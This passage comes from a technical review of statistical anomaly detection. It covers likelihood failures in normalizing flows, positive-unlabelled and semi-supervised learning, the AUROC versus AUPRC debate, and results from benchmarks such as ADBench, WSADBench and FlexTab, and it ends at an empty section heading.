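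Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that under mild conditions an invertible change of coordinates can produce any ranking of points by density. In their example, which uses ordinary colour values, about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The white pixels all fall into a tiny volume of colour space, so the density there is as high as among the black ones. A perfect density model flags the dark grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice, and treats the white ones as normal.

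They conclude that a detector needs explicit prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly. One way to supply it is to divide the density of the data by the density of a chosen background distribution, which makes the score independent of the coordinates. But the user then has to guess how the anomalies are distributed, and µ represents the same assumption in the work of Steinwart and colleagues. Kasieczka and colleagues advise caution because scores depend on the coordinates, and they recommend trying several sets of coordinates, since none is best for every kind of anomaly.

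### Networks that preferred the wrong pictures

For a long time, researchers usually blamed poor density-based detection on the lack of good density estimates for data with thousands of features. *Normalizing flows* seemed to offer a solution. These networks transform data into a simple distribution through invertible steps, so the change-of-variables formula gives the model's density exactly.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow-based generative model, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits on average, and the house numbers needed only 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a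 typical house number was some 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

In a simplified flow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to the averages and variances of the two image sets. House-number images have a similar average to CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they resemble the narrow rare class at the centre of the bell curve. In high dimensions, that centre can be empty even though the density is highest there. With 3,072 independent normal features, nearly every item lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre.

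*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) supports the link with simple images, reporting that the reversal is most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the outliers. It also finds that partly trained flows do at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. But Nalisnick and colleagues saw the reversal throughout training and concluded that early stopping could not prevent it, so early stopping is at best an unreliable remedy.

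Other researchers have corrected the likelihood for the complexity of the image or divided it by the likelihood under a second model. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adds more noise to an image the less it resembles a stored set of common ones, so that rare images receive lower likelihoods than common ones, as expected. This order holds even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that it comes mostly from the comparison with the stored images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the paradox as a limit on likelihood scores.

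Tables of ordinary measurements seem much less affected by this problem. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple normalizing flow on half of the normal items in each of 47 such data sets, and it competed well with 13 other detectors. They attribute this to the data having fewer features, usually below 100, and weaker correlations between them.

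Their definition of failure is lenient, though, because a flow fails only if most other detectors beat it by more than a trivial margin. On a data set called yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, so an investigator would have done better to read its list from the bottom. This did not count as a failure because, although seven of the 13 other detectors beat it, one did so by only 0.0002. Most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5, and the most likely explanation is that the rare items lie where the common ones are dense.

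## What do a few labelled rare items add to a mass of unlabelled data?

An anomaly detector that has learned the common class perfectly can still rank the rare items last, because it has no information about where they lie. In many searches, though, some rare items are already known. A bank may have 500 payments it knows are fraudulent and a million that nobody has checked. How much the 500 help depends on how they came to be labelled and whether the undiscovered frauds resemble them.

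### Treating unlabelled items as common

Learning from a few labelled rare items and a mass of unlabelled data is called *positive-unlabelled learning*. The crudest method is to label every unchecked payment as common and train an ordinary classifier, although some of those payments are fraudulent and so wrongly labelled. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) prove that these wrong labels do not harm the ranking if every rare item has the same chance c of being labelled, whatever its features. They call this assumption "selected completely at random".

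The classifier now estimates the probability g(x) that an item with features x is labelled. An item has a label only if it is rare and somebody has labelled it, so

$$g(x) = c\;p(x)$$

where p(x) is the true probability that the item is rare. Suppose that a million payments include 10,000 frauds and the bank has labelled 500 of them at random, so that c is 0.05. A payment with a 90% probability of being fraudulent gets a score of 0.045, and one with a 10% probability gets 0.005. Even a certain fraud scores only 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags nothing, although the payments are in exactly the right order. Moving the threshold to 0.5c, or 0.025, gives the labels with the fewest errors.

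An investigator who works down a list doesn't need to know c, but anyone who wants labels or probabilities does. Elkan and Noto recommend estimating c by averaging the scores of held-out labelled items. Their proof assumes each of these items has a true probability of 1, which holds only if the classes do not overlap. For the two normal curves centred on 0 and 2, with a base rate of 1%, the average true probability among rare items is only about 0.16, so the estimate of c would be 0.008 instead of 0.05. Dividing the scores by this estimate would make every probability about six times too high, and the bank would conclude that 6% of its payments were fraudulent.

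The method worked well on proteins, where the classes hardly overlapped. Elkan and Noto had 2,453 records from a specialised database and 4,906 from a general one, and they knew that 348 of the general records also belonged in the specialised database. A classifier that treated all 4,906 as negative had an AUROC of 0.9895, against 0.9912 for one trained on the correct labels. This was an easy case, since 88% of the positive records were already labelled. If only 5% of the rare items were labelled (c = 0.05), the other 95% would carry the wrong training label. With unlimited data the classifier would still rank items correctly, but it would have few labelled rare examples to learn from.

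### Labels that are not a random sample

If some rare items are more likely to be labelled than others, the constant c becomes a function e(x), the *propensity score*, and the classifier learns e(x)p(x). Suppose customers report half of all large frauds but only 1% of small ones, because they overlook small sums. A large payment with a 10% probability of being fraudulent then scores 0.05, and a small one with a 90% probability scores 0.009. The investigator would open the large one first, and changing the threshold would not correct this because the payments would stay in the same wrong order.

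A type of fraud that nobody has ever reported has a propensity of zero, so its score is zero even though it is fraud. Training on examples of that type is worse than having none, because they are all labelled "common".

In real searches, the labelled rare items are seldom a random sample of all the rare items. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, Pang, Shen and van den Hengel (2019) give two typical sources of labels, which are intrusions caught by an existing detection system and card frauds reported by customers and confirmed by banks. Both sources over-represent cases that are easy to notice. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing corrections either require an estimate of the propensity scores (each rare item's probability of being labelled) or rest on overly restrictive assumptions about how items come to be labelled.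 Propensity scores are hard to estimate because the cases people overlook have no labels.

### Comparing the unlabelled data with known common items

It is often easier to collect items known to be common, for instance from a controlled experiment. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, and then Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that such a sample and a large unlabelled one are enough to find the best detector, with no labelled rare items and no assumption about what rare items look like. ("Semi-supervised" here means labelled common items plus unlabelled ones.) The trick is to train a classifier to tell the unlabelled sample from the known common one. If f_X is the density of the unlabelled data, then

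$$\frac{f_X(x)}{f_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\Lambda(x)$$

The right-hand side rises with the likelihood ratio Λ whenever π is above zero, so sorting items by the left-hand side gives the best possible order.

The rare class that the density detector failed to find has a standard deviation of 0.1 and lies at the centre of a standard normal common class. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio f_X/f₀ is 1.09 at zero and falls to 0.99 further out, so the rare items appear as a 9% excess at the centre. Detecting this excess takes a lot of data. With 1,000 items in each sample, about 86 unlabelled items and 80 known common ones lie within 0.1 of zero, and chance alone produces differences of around 12, larger than the excess of about 6. With 100,000 in each, the excess is about 600, well above the chance variation of about 120.

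The result requires not only π > 0 but also that the two samples be independent and that the common items in both follow the same distribution. If the average of the common class differs by a tenth of a standard deviation between the samples, the ratio at x = 2 is about 1.2, so a harmless payment there outranks the rare items in the middle. Particle physicists, who compare pairs of mixed samples, have to guard against the same error.

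The family of classifiers must also meet a technical condition. For every permitted false-positive rate, it must contain a classifier that has the best recall within that limit and a false-positive rate exactly equal to it. Linear classifiers and decision trees meet this condition if the common class has a density.

Rarity makes small errors expensive. Let L_X be the amount by which the classifier's share of unflagged items in the unlabelled data exceeds the smallest possible, and ε the amount by which its false-positive rate exceeds the limit. Blanchard and colleagues prove that

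$$\text{excess share of rare items missed} \;\le\; \frac{L_X + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{\pi}$$

If both errors are 0.1 percentage points and π is 1%, the classifier's miss rate on rare items may be up to 20 percentage points higher than the best classifier's. If π is 0.1%, the same errors give no guarantee. If π is zero, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier can only guess.

As a safeguard, Blanchard and colleagues mix some artificial, evenly spread points into the unlabelled data. If the data contain no real rare items, the classifier learns to separate common items from the artificial points, which Steinwart and colleagues had shown is ordinary density-based detection. If there are many real rare items, they outweigh the artificial points. The table gives the AUROC on two of their 18 data sets, with half as many artificial points as unlabelled items. A density detector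 scored 0.415 on the first data set and 0.793 on the second.

| Share of rare items in the unlabelled data | Splice data, comparison only | Splice data, with artificial points | Heart data, comparison only | Heart data, with artificial points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.935 | 0.921 | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| 20% | 0.702 | 0.764 | 0.690 | 0.789 |
| 10% | 0.630 | 0.584 | 0.593 | 0.776 |
| 0% | 0.523 | 0.493 | 0.506 | 0.750 |

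On the splice data, the density detector did worse than chance, and comparing the samples helped even when only a tenth of the unlabelled items were rare. On the heart data, low density identified rare items well, and comparing the samples did better only when half the unlabelled items were rare. The samples were small, with at most 50 unlabelled items for the heart data and about 1,000 for the splice data. The lowest base rate above zero was 10%, so these tests give little evidence about searches where one item in a thousand is rare.

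The same comparison can prove that rare items are present, but not that they are absent. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower bound on π that holds for any pair of distributions. They also show that no useful upper bound of that kind exists, because a rare class may be arbitrarily hard to tell from the common one.

### Adding labels to an anomaly detector

A third group of methods starts with a model of the common class and uses the few labels to adjust it. Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2013) argue for this starting point in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*. Most semi-supervised classifiers assume that neighbouring items share a class, and spread the known labels through the clusters they find. A new kind of attack forms a cluster with no labelled member, so the classifier has no basis for labelling it an attack.

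They illustrated this with two clusters of common items and one small cluster of anomalies, then added two new anomaly clusters at test time. A supervised classifier and a semi-supervised one did well as long as the test data resembled the training data, but with the new clusters, both did worse than a detector trained without labels.

Their own method, SSAD, draws a ball around the common class. Let D be an item's distance from the centre, R the radius of the ball and γ a margin. Training minimises

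$$R^2-\kappa\gamma+\eta_u\!\!\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\!\!\max(0,\,D^2-R^2)+\eta_l\Big[\sum_{\text{known common}}\!\!\max(0,\,\gamma+D^2-R^2)+\sum_{\text{known rare}}\!\!\max(0,\,\gamma+R^2-D^2)\Big]$$

The constants κ, η_u and η_l set the balance between keeping the ball small, enclosing most unlabelled items, and placing labelled items on the correct side of the boundary by a wide margin. Without labels, the method is the older *support vector data description*. It can first map the items into another space and measure the distance D there, so the region it draws in the original space need not be round.

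On web traffic with disguised attacks, the detector without labels scored 70% on a measure limited to false-positive rates up to 1%. With 15% of the training data labelled, SSAD separated the attacks almost perfectly, although no type of attack appeared in both the training and the test data. A variant that could learn only from the labelled attacks gained about five points. Since 96.6% of the training items were normal, nearly all the labelled items were too, and knowing that a borderline item was harmless seems to have helped more than having a few examples of attacks.

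*Deep SAD*, by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, replaces the fixed mapping with a neural network. The network turns each item into a point, and D is that point's distance from a fixed centre. For n unlabelled and m labelled items, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\Big[\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} D^2+\eta\sum_{\text{known common}} D^2+\eta\sum_{\text{known rare}}\frac{1}{D^2}\Big]$$

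plus the usual penalty on large weights. Unlabelled and known common items are pulled towards the centre, and known rare items are pushed away. Ruff and colleagues first tried −D² for the rare items, but that term can fall without limit and training diverged. The inverse can't fall below zero. It costs 100 at a distance of 0.1, 1 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 10, so a rare item that is already far away has almost no further influence. Nor does the loss require the rare items to lie near each other, which suits a class whose members may have nothing in common. Rare items hidden among the unlabelled data still get pulled inwards, and every method in their tests did worse as the number of these grew.

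Pang and colleagues' *DevNet* has the network output a score s(x) directly. The method draws 5,000 reference scores from a standard normal curve and measures how many of their standard deviations s(x) lies above their mean. If dev(x) is that number, the loss is

$$|\text{dev}(x)|\ \text{ for an unlabelled item}\qquad\quad \max(0,\;a-\text{dev}(x))\ \text{ for a known rare item}$$

so the network learns to give ordinary items scores near the reference mean and known rare items scores at least a standard deviations above it. Pang and colleagues used labels for between 0.08% and 6% of the anomalies in each data set. They expected the network to learn what normal items look like and so to give high scores to new kinds of anomaly as well. They also set their task apart from positive-unlabelled learning, which assumes that future rare items resemble the labelled ones.

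The loss doesn't guarantee this, though, because it constrains scores only where there are training items. In the earlier example, the common class lies around 0, the known rare items around 4 and a new type around −4. If the network is only a weighted sum and the labelled items carry enough weight, DevNet's score rises with x, so the new type scores lower than nearly all the common items, as it did with logistic regression. Deep SAD with an equally simple network scores items by their distance from the centre and finds both types. Larger networks are less predictable, but of the two methods only Deep SAD builds a closed region around the common class into its score.

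### When labels make a detector worse

A closed region does not give complete protection either. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained neural detectors on common items alone and then again with one labelled type of anomaly added. They compared the two versions' recall on each type of anomaly at the same false-positive rate. The pattern was the same for several kinds of detector on three data sets.

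In one experiment, the common class was pictures of tops and the labelled anomalies were pictures of shirts, which look much like tops. The labels made Deep SAD much better at finding shirts and similar garments such as pullovers. Its recall on dissimilar items such as boots was about the same as without labels or significantly lower. In data on misuse of the mobile radio spectrum, labels for one type of misuse raised recall on that type and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but lowered it on two other types by more than 50%.

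When the labelled anomalies were sneakers, which look nothing like tops, recall on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags rose to 0.8 or more and hardly changed for the other types. Labelling both shirts and sneakers improved recall on most types, but recall on trousers fell for all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried.

They suspect that labelled anomalies close to the common class force larger changes in the scores. A network with two features and one weight for each shows how this could happen in Deep SAD. The pull towards the centre shrinks both weights at the same relative rate. A labelled anomaly that differs from the centre by d in the first feature only adds a penalty proportional to 1/(w₁²d²), which pushes the first weight back up. Distances then depend mostly on the first feature, and an anomaly that differs only in the second becomes hard to detect. For the same weights, the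 push is sixteen times weaker if the labelled anomaly is four times as far out. With long enough training the second weight approaches zero in either case, so the result also depends on when training stops.

These results are compatible with the gains that Ruff and colleagues report for Deep SAD. They labelled one of nine anomaly types and averaged the AUROC over all nine, and an average can rise while recall on some types falls. Someone who mostly expects more of the known types may accept that, but someone worried about new types can't tell from the average whether recall on them has fallen.

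Checking for the loss requires a large validation set. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of validation items needed to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors to within ε grows as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among those items. With 1% anomalies, the bound is about a hundred times as large as with 10%. The validation set must also contain the types in question, which is impossible for types that haven't yet appeared.

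Later work has found the same weakness in other methods. *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes overfitting to the labelled anomalies as a common problem, which is worst when there are few of them or when new types appear. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) maps the scores of three models on pictures of metal nuts. DevNet gave high scores to the known types of defect and scores near zero to new types, even those close to the known ones. GANomaly, which was trained only on normal items, found both but raised too many false alarms. LimiX drew a compact boundary that included both known and new defects, so using labels does not have to make a model poor at detecting new types.

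## Which approach finds the most rare items in benchmark tests?

Benchmarks compare many methods on the same data sets. In recent ones, the best method depends on how many rare items are labelled, but the number of labels a classifier needs to outperform an anomaly detector differs between benchmarks. This is partly because nearly all of them report AUROC or AUPRC, averaged over data sets, and the two can rank the same methods differently.

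### What AUROC and AUPRC reward

Suppose a million items include 1,000 rare ones. Detector A puts all 1,000 at the top of its list. Detector B puts 999 common items first and the rare ones directly after them. An investigator who opens 500 cases finds 500 rare items with A and none with B, yet their AUROCs are 1.000 and 0.999. AUROC averages the share of rare items found over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the first 0.1%, which determines what this investigator finds, makes up only a thousandth of that range. AUPRC, by contrast, is 1.00 for A and 0.31 for B. Drummond and Holte complain that the measures researchers adopted in place of accuracy, whatever their other merits, tend to "obscure the severe imbalance problem".

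McDermott and colleagues dispute the common claim that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever the classes are imbalanced. They compare how much each measure rises when a model corrects a single mistake by swapping a common item with the rare item ranked directly below it. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. With 10 rare and 990 common items, any such swap adds about 0.0001 to AUROC. Moving a rare item from second place to first adds 0.05 to average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, while moving the last rare item from place 501 to place 500 adds about 0.000004.

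The choice between AUROC and AUPRC therefore depends on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the class is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows yet how they will be used. They also recommend it when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the cases that screening misses lie far down the list. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for expensive tests. An investigator working from the top of a list is in much the same position, so AUPRC suits her better. They also point out that an AUROC that makes a model look better than it is doesn't matter in a comparison, as long as the score rises for the right improvements.

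When base rates differ between groups in the data, AUPRC can favor the group with the higher rate. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that raised overall AUPRC most. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. On four real data sets, the effect was unclear where the groups had similar base rates and larger where the rates differed more. A fraud team that tunes its model on AUPRC may therefore be neglecting the countries where fraud is least common.

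The claim they dispute has spread widely. They searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make it. Of these, 167 cited no source and 135 cited only sources that don't make the claim.

AUPRC is also harder to average across data sets. A random order scores 0.35 when 35% of the items are rare and 0.001 when 0.1% are, so the mean depends on which data sets are included as well as on the methods. In one group of tests on video, the data set accounted for 82% of the variation in AUPRC and the choice of classifier for 6%. For AUROC, the figures were 32% and 11%.

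### How much twenty rare items can show

If a detector finds 18 of the 20 rare items in a test set, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 68% to 99%. A detector with a true recall of 70% would do at least this well in about one test in 28. If the detector finds 180 of 200 rare items, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

Many benchmark data sets have fewer than 20 rare items to test on. WDBC, a medical data set in most of the benchmarks below, has 367 items, of which 10 (2.7%) are rare. Researchers usually keep 30% of the data for testing, which leaves three rare items, so recall can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Averaging over dozens of data sets cancels much of this noise, but it's unwise to pick a method because it won on the one data set that looks most like one's own.

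### From a few labels to all of them

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the largest comparison at the time, tested 30 methods on 57 data sets. Fourteen were anomaly detectors that use no labels, seven were semi-supervised and nine were supervised classifiers. Every method kept its default settings. When the researchers labelled 1% of the anomalies in the training data, the other 99% stayed there unlabelled, so a supervised classifier had to treat them as common items.

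With 1% of the anomalies labelled, the median AUROC was 75.6% for semi-supervised methods and 60.8% for supervised ones. With 5% labelled, the medians were 81.0% and 72.7%. Most semi-supervised methods needed only 1% to beat the best unsupervised detector, while most supervised classifiers needed 10%. With all the anomalies labelled, the two groups performed about equally well. Results varied widely within the groups, though. Methods that combine many decision trees had a median of 76.5% with 1% labelled, about the same as the semi-supervised median.

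Labelling 1% of the anomalies gives very few labelled items because this benchmark capped each data set at 10,000 items, according to Wei and Armanfard (2026) in *ICLAD*. If 5% of the items are anomalies and 70% of the data is used for training, 1% of the training anomalies is three or four items. Han and colleagues included only data sets with less than 40% anomalies, so there are at most 28 labelled items.

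No detector without labels was significantly better than all the others over the 57 data sets. The differences were much clearer when Han and colleagues made artificial anomalies of a single type. They fitted a model to the normal items of each data set and then altered it in four ways:

- local anomalies came from the same clusters as normal items, but with five times the variance;
- global anomalies were spread evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the data;
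- dependency anomalies had ordinary values for each feature, but the features no longer varied together;
- clustered anomalies formed groups far from the normal items.

The local outlier factor was the best detector for local anomalies, and the nearest-neighbour distance was best for global and dependency anomalies. On these three types, most methods that used labels did worse than the best detector that used none. XGBOD, which adds the scores of several anomaly detectors to the features of a boosted-tree classifier, did worse than the local outlier factor on local anomalies until more than half of the anomalies had labels. The other methods that used labels did worse than the local outlier factor however many anomalies had labels.

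These results are less surprising given how the global and local anomalies were generated, which comes close to the cases in which low density is exactly the right score. The best detector also depends on the type of anomaly. The local outlier factor did badly on clustered anomalies. For these, a few labels were enough to beat every detector, because a few members of a tight group show where the rest are. Someone who knows what kind of anomaly to expect can pick the right detector and may do better than with a handful of labels, but the benchmark gives little help to someone who doesn't know.

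Han and colleagues also copied the anomalies in the training and test data up to six times. The median AUROC of detectors trained without labels fell by 16%, while the scores of semi-supervised and supervised methods hardly changed. Copying test anomalies doesn't change AUROC, so the drop came from the training data, where the copies make one another look ordinary.

### WSADBench

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* describes WSADBench, a larger benchmark that the same research group has since built. It covers 36 methods and 61 data sets (47 tabular, five image, five text and four video), and the group ran more than 700,000 experiments. The table gives the mean AUPRC on the tabular data sets for each share of training anomalies that were labeled. The median for detectors that use no labels was 0.365.

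| Method | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet (semi-supervised) | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Deep SAD (semi-supervised) | 0.379 | 0.568 | 0.752 | 0.813 |
| XGBOD (detector scores plus boosted trees) | 0.481 | 0.688 | 0.816 | 0.864 |
| XGBoost (supervised) | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |
| CatBoost (supervised) | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 0.528 | 0.770 | 0.864 | 0.900 |
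| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.570 | 0.773 | 0.872 | 0.902 |

DevNet scores higher than CatBoost when 1% of the anomalies are labelled, but CatBoost leads at 10% and is far ahead when all of them are labelled. A method's family is a poor guide to performance when labels are scarce. CatBoost and XGBoost are both boosted trees, but their scores at 1% differ by 0.28, eight times the gap between DevNet and CatBoost. At that level, XGBoost does worse than a typical detector that uses no labels.

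The paper concludes that specialised anomaly methods are the best choice only when labels are extremely scarce. Its results support this for tables but not for images and text, where specialised methods led at almost every label level. With full labels, Deep SAD had the best result on images among the semi-supervised methods and supervised classifiers, with 0.826 against 0.802 for CatBoost. On text, the best was REPEN, a semi-supervised method that learns new features from a few labelled anomalies, with 0.741 against CatBoost's 0.686. The image and text data sets consist of hundreds of features that a pretrained network computed from each picture or text.

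Adding up to 1,000 unlabelled items barely helped when only one anomaly was labelled, but with 50 labelled anomalies it raised the AUPRC of some methods by more than 0.40. Mislabelling normal items as anomalies did more harm than the opposite mistake. Most methods can tolerate anomalies hidden among the unlabelled items, but normal items labelled as anomalies distort what the methods learn about the rare class.

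### Models that read the training data as input

A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained once on a huge number of tables. Given the training items and labels for a new problem, along with the new items, it outputs a probability for each new item without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. WSADBench gave these models the labelled anomalies as one class and all unlabelled items as the other, which is the crude form of positive-unlabelled learning.

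The advantage of these models appears quickly when one counts labelled anomalies instead of taking a percentage. The values are again mean AUPRC on the 47 tables:

| Labelled anomalies | DevNet | CatBoost | TabPFN | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.457 | 0.415 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.735 | 0.761 |
| 50 | 0.697 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.859 |

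DevNet leads only when there is a single labelled anomaly, and even then the differences between the best families of methods were not statistically significant. With five labels, TabICLv2 is 0.10 ahead. The lead of foundation models over DevNet tended to be smaller on data with many features and on data where a straight boundary separates the classes well.

Two foundation models from 2026 handle anomaly detection with and without labels. Wei and Armanfard trained ICLAD on millions of artificial tables. Some had only normal training items, while in others up to 40% of the training items were anomalies, with some or none of them labelled. Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026), in *FlexTab*, used about 300,000 real tables, taking a column as the target and treating its rarer values as anomalies. Both teams tested their models on the ADBench data. The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent,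 from the FlexTab tests.

| Method | No labels | Only normal items in training | 1% of anomalies labelled | 5% labelled | 100% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 69.7 | 81.4 | – | – | – |
| FlexTab-AD | 73.8 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 93.2 |
| TabICL | – | – | 82.6 | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| XGBOD | – | – | 75.7 | 83.2 | 93.2 |
| DevNet | – | – | 69.3 | 77.0 | 91.0 |

With 1% labelled, all the in-context models beat the older methods. Without labels, nearly all the methods were statistically indistinguishable, as Han and colleagues had found four years earlier. When the training data held only normal items, the decades-old nearest-neighbour detector had the best average rank, and no newer method was significantly better.

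Wei and Armanfard found much the same. ICLAD had the highest average AUROC with clean training data, but it was not significantly different from a variant of nearest neighbours. In their tests with labels, ICLAD beat every competitor, but these were all older semi-supervised methods such as DevNet and Deep SAD. They did not test CatBoost or TabPFN, and the FlexTab results suggest that TabPFN, at least, would have been much harder to beat.

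Polewczyk and colleagues also tried comparing an unlabelled sample with items known to be normal. Given both, FlexTab-AD reached an AUROC of 90.7%, against 82.0% with the normal items alone and 87.3% with 5% of the anomalies labelled. However, the set-up made the task easier, because the method works less well when rare items are scarcer in the unlabelled sample. That sample contained all the anomalies and only half of the normal items, so a data set with 5% anomalies produced a sample with 9.5%.

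FlexTab has another advantage that is hard to measure. Its developers found a few of the test data sets among its 300,000 training tables, though they describe the overlap as light.

### New kinds of anomaly

All the results so far come from random splits, so the test data contains the same types of anomalies as the training data. WSADBench tests new types separately, on six collections of textures, objects and medical data whose anomalies fall into several classes. The training data had labels for some of the classes, and the share of test anomalies from unknown classes ranged from zero to 100%.

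DevNet and two similar specialised methods did best when the known classes lay far from the normal items and the unknown ones lay close to them. In that case they ranked first, ahead of even the foundation models, as long as no unknown class appeared. Their performance fell steeply as the unknown share grew, and at moderate shares they were behind both the foundation models and boosted trees. When the known classes lay close to the normal items, they were behind even before any unknown class appeared. These results are the reverse of what DevNet's designers expected.

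The performance of a detector that models only normal items should not depend on which anomalies are new. GANomaly is such a detector, and its performance held steady as the share of unknown anomalies grew, but it was usually no better than ordinary unsupervised detectors. In Lau and colleagues' tests on network attacks, however, a one-class support vector machine beat a supervised one on all three new types. How well a method detects new types seems to depend heavily on the data, but six datasets are too few to show which properties of the data matter.

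### Counting rare items

A benchmark that varies only the share of labelled anomalies can't show whether the share or the number matters. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, varied both in a simulation of factory faults. Healthy items form three clusters, and faulty items form a shell around the middle cluster, in the gaps between it and the other two. Each item has either two or ten features. Because the distributions are known, the best possible AUROC is also known to be 99%. They trained 14 detectors on 1,000 to 10,000 items, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty.

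The table is for ten features and a fault rate of 0.5%. Each range contains the AUROC, in percent, of 95% of the simulations.

| Method | 5 faults | 10 faults | 25 faults | 50 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 95.4–97.5 | 96.5–97.5 | 96.8–97.4 | 96.9–97.4 |
| XGBOD | 87.0–96.3 | 88.5–97.1 | 94.7–97.7 | 96.7–98.1 |
| CatBoost | 88.4–95.2 | 88.3–93.9 | 90.2–94.6 | 93.9–96.5 |
| Support vector machine | 35.5–92.2 | 51.4–95.1 | 91.7–96.7 | 94.8–97.5 |
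| DevNet | 65.4–84.5 | 74.3–89.8 | 88.2–93.4 | 91.8–94.7 |

As the number of faults grows, the nearest-neighbour detector barely improves, while the methods that learn from the faults start far behind and catch up. With five faults, a support vector machine can do worse than a random order. The number of faults mattered more than the number of healthy items. When Wheat and colleagues changed only the number of healthy items, the results rarely changed significantly. Up to 20 faults, detectors that model only healthy items were always the best group. With two features, supervised classifiers became the best group at between 25 and 50 faults. With ten features, hybrids such as XGBOD became the best group at 40.

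Wheat and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour detector and similar methods "unsupervised", but they used labels to remove all the faulty items from these detectors' training data and to choose settings such as the number of neighbours. Their comparison is therefore between using labels to clean the training data and using them to learn from the faults. A factory with no labels can't do either. In the FlexTab tests, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 81.4% with clean training data and 69.7% without labels, but contamination may not explain the whole gap because the test data also differed. The simulated faults also help the nearest-neighbour detector because they lie where healthy items are scarce.

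The simulation also shows that choosing a method using only a few rare items is risky. With five faults and five-fold cross-validation, each validation set contains a single fault. Wheat and colleagues picked the detector with the best validation AUROC in each run and then tested it on 40,960 new items. With two features, its AUROC was up to 48 points lower than in validation, compared with at most about four points lower when there were 50 faults. With five faults, XGBOD had the best validation AUROC most often, in 28% of runs, but it wasn't among the five detectors that most often did best on the new items. The miss rate was a much less stable guide than AUROC, so recall figures from a handful of faults are the least reliable.

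### Why the studies disagree

With 1% of anomalies labelled, the ADBench data sets usually had only a few labels, well below the 30 to 50 at which Wheat and colleagues saw methods with labels overtake those without. Yet most semi-supervised methods in ADBench still beat the best detector without labels. There are two likely reasons for the difference. Detectors in ADBench had to train on data that still contained the anomalies, while those in the factory simulation had clean data. The simulated faults were also spread over about 200 small clusters, so five labels gave very little information about the rest.

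The ranking of methods can also change with the metric. With 1% labelled, DevNet has a much higher AUPRC than Deep SAD in WSADBench, 0.555 against 0.379, and is slightly ahead of TabPFN. In the FlexTab tests, which report AUROC, DevNet is behind both, with 69.3% against 72.5% for Deep SAD and 78.4% for TabPFN. The data and software versions differ somewhat, but the same pattern would appear if DevNet ranked anomalies like its labelled ones at the top and scattered the others through the list. That would also fit its weakness on new types. DevNet might therefore suit an investigator who has time for only a few cases, but not one who has to find nearly every anomaly.

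Smaller choices of procedure also affect results. Most earlier studies of video anomalies reported the training stage that scored best on the test set, but users can't know which stage that is. When WSADBench scored every method at the end of training, AR-Net came first of the seven specialised methods, although it is one of the oldest and simplest. Deep SAD, which wasn't designed for video and ignores the order of the frames, scored slightly higher than AR-Net, at 0.453 against 0.441.

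### Benchmark rates and real ones

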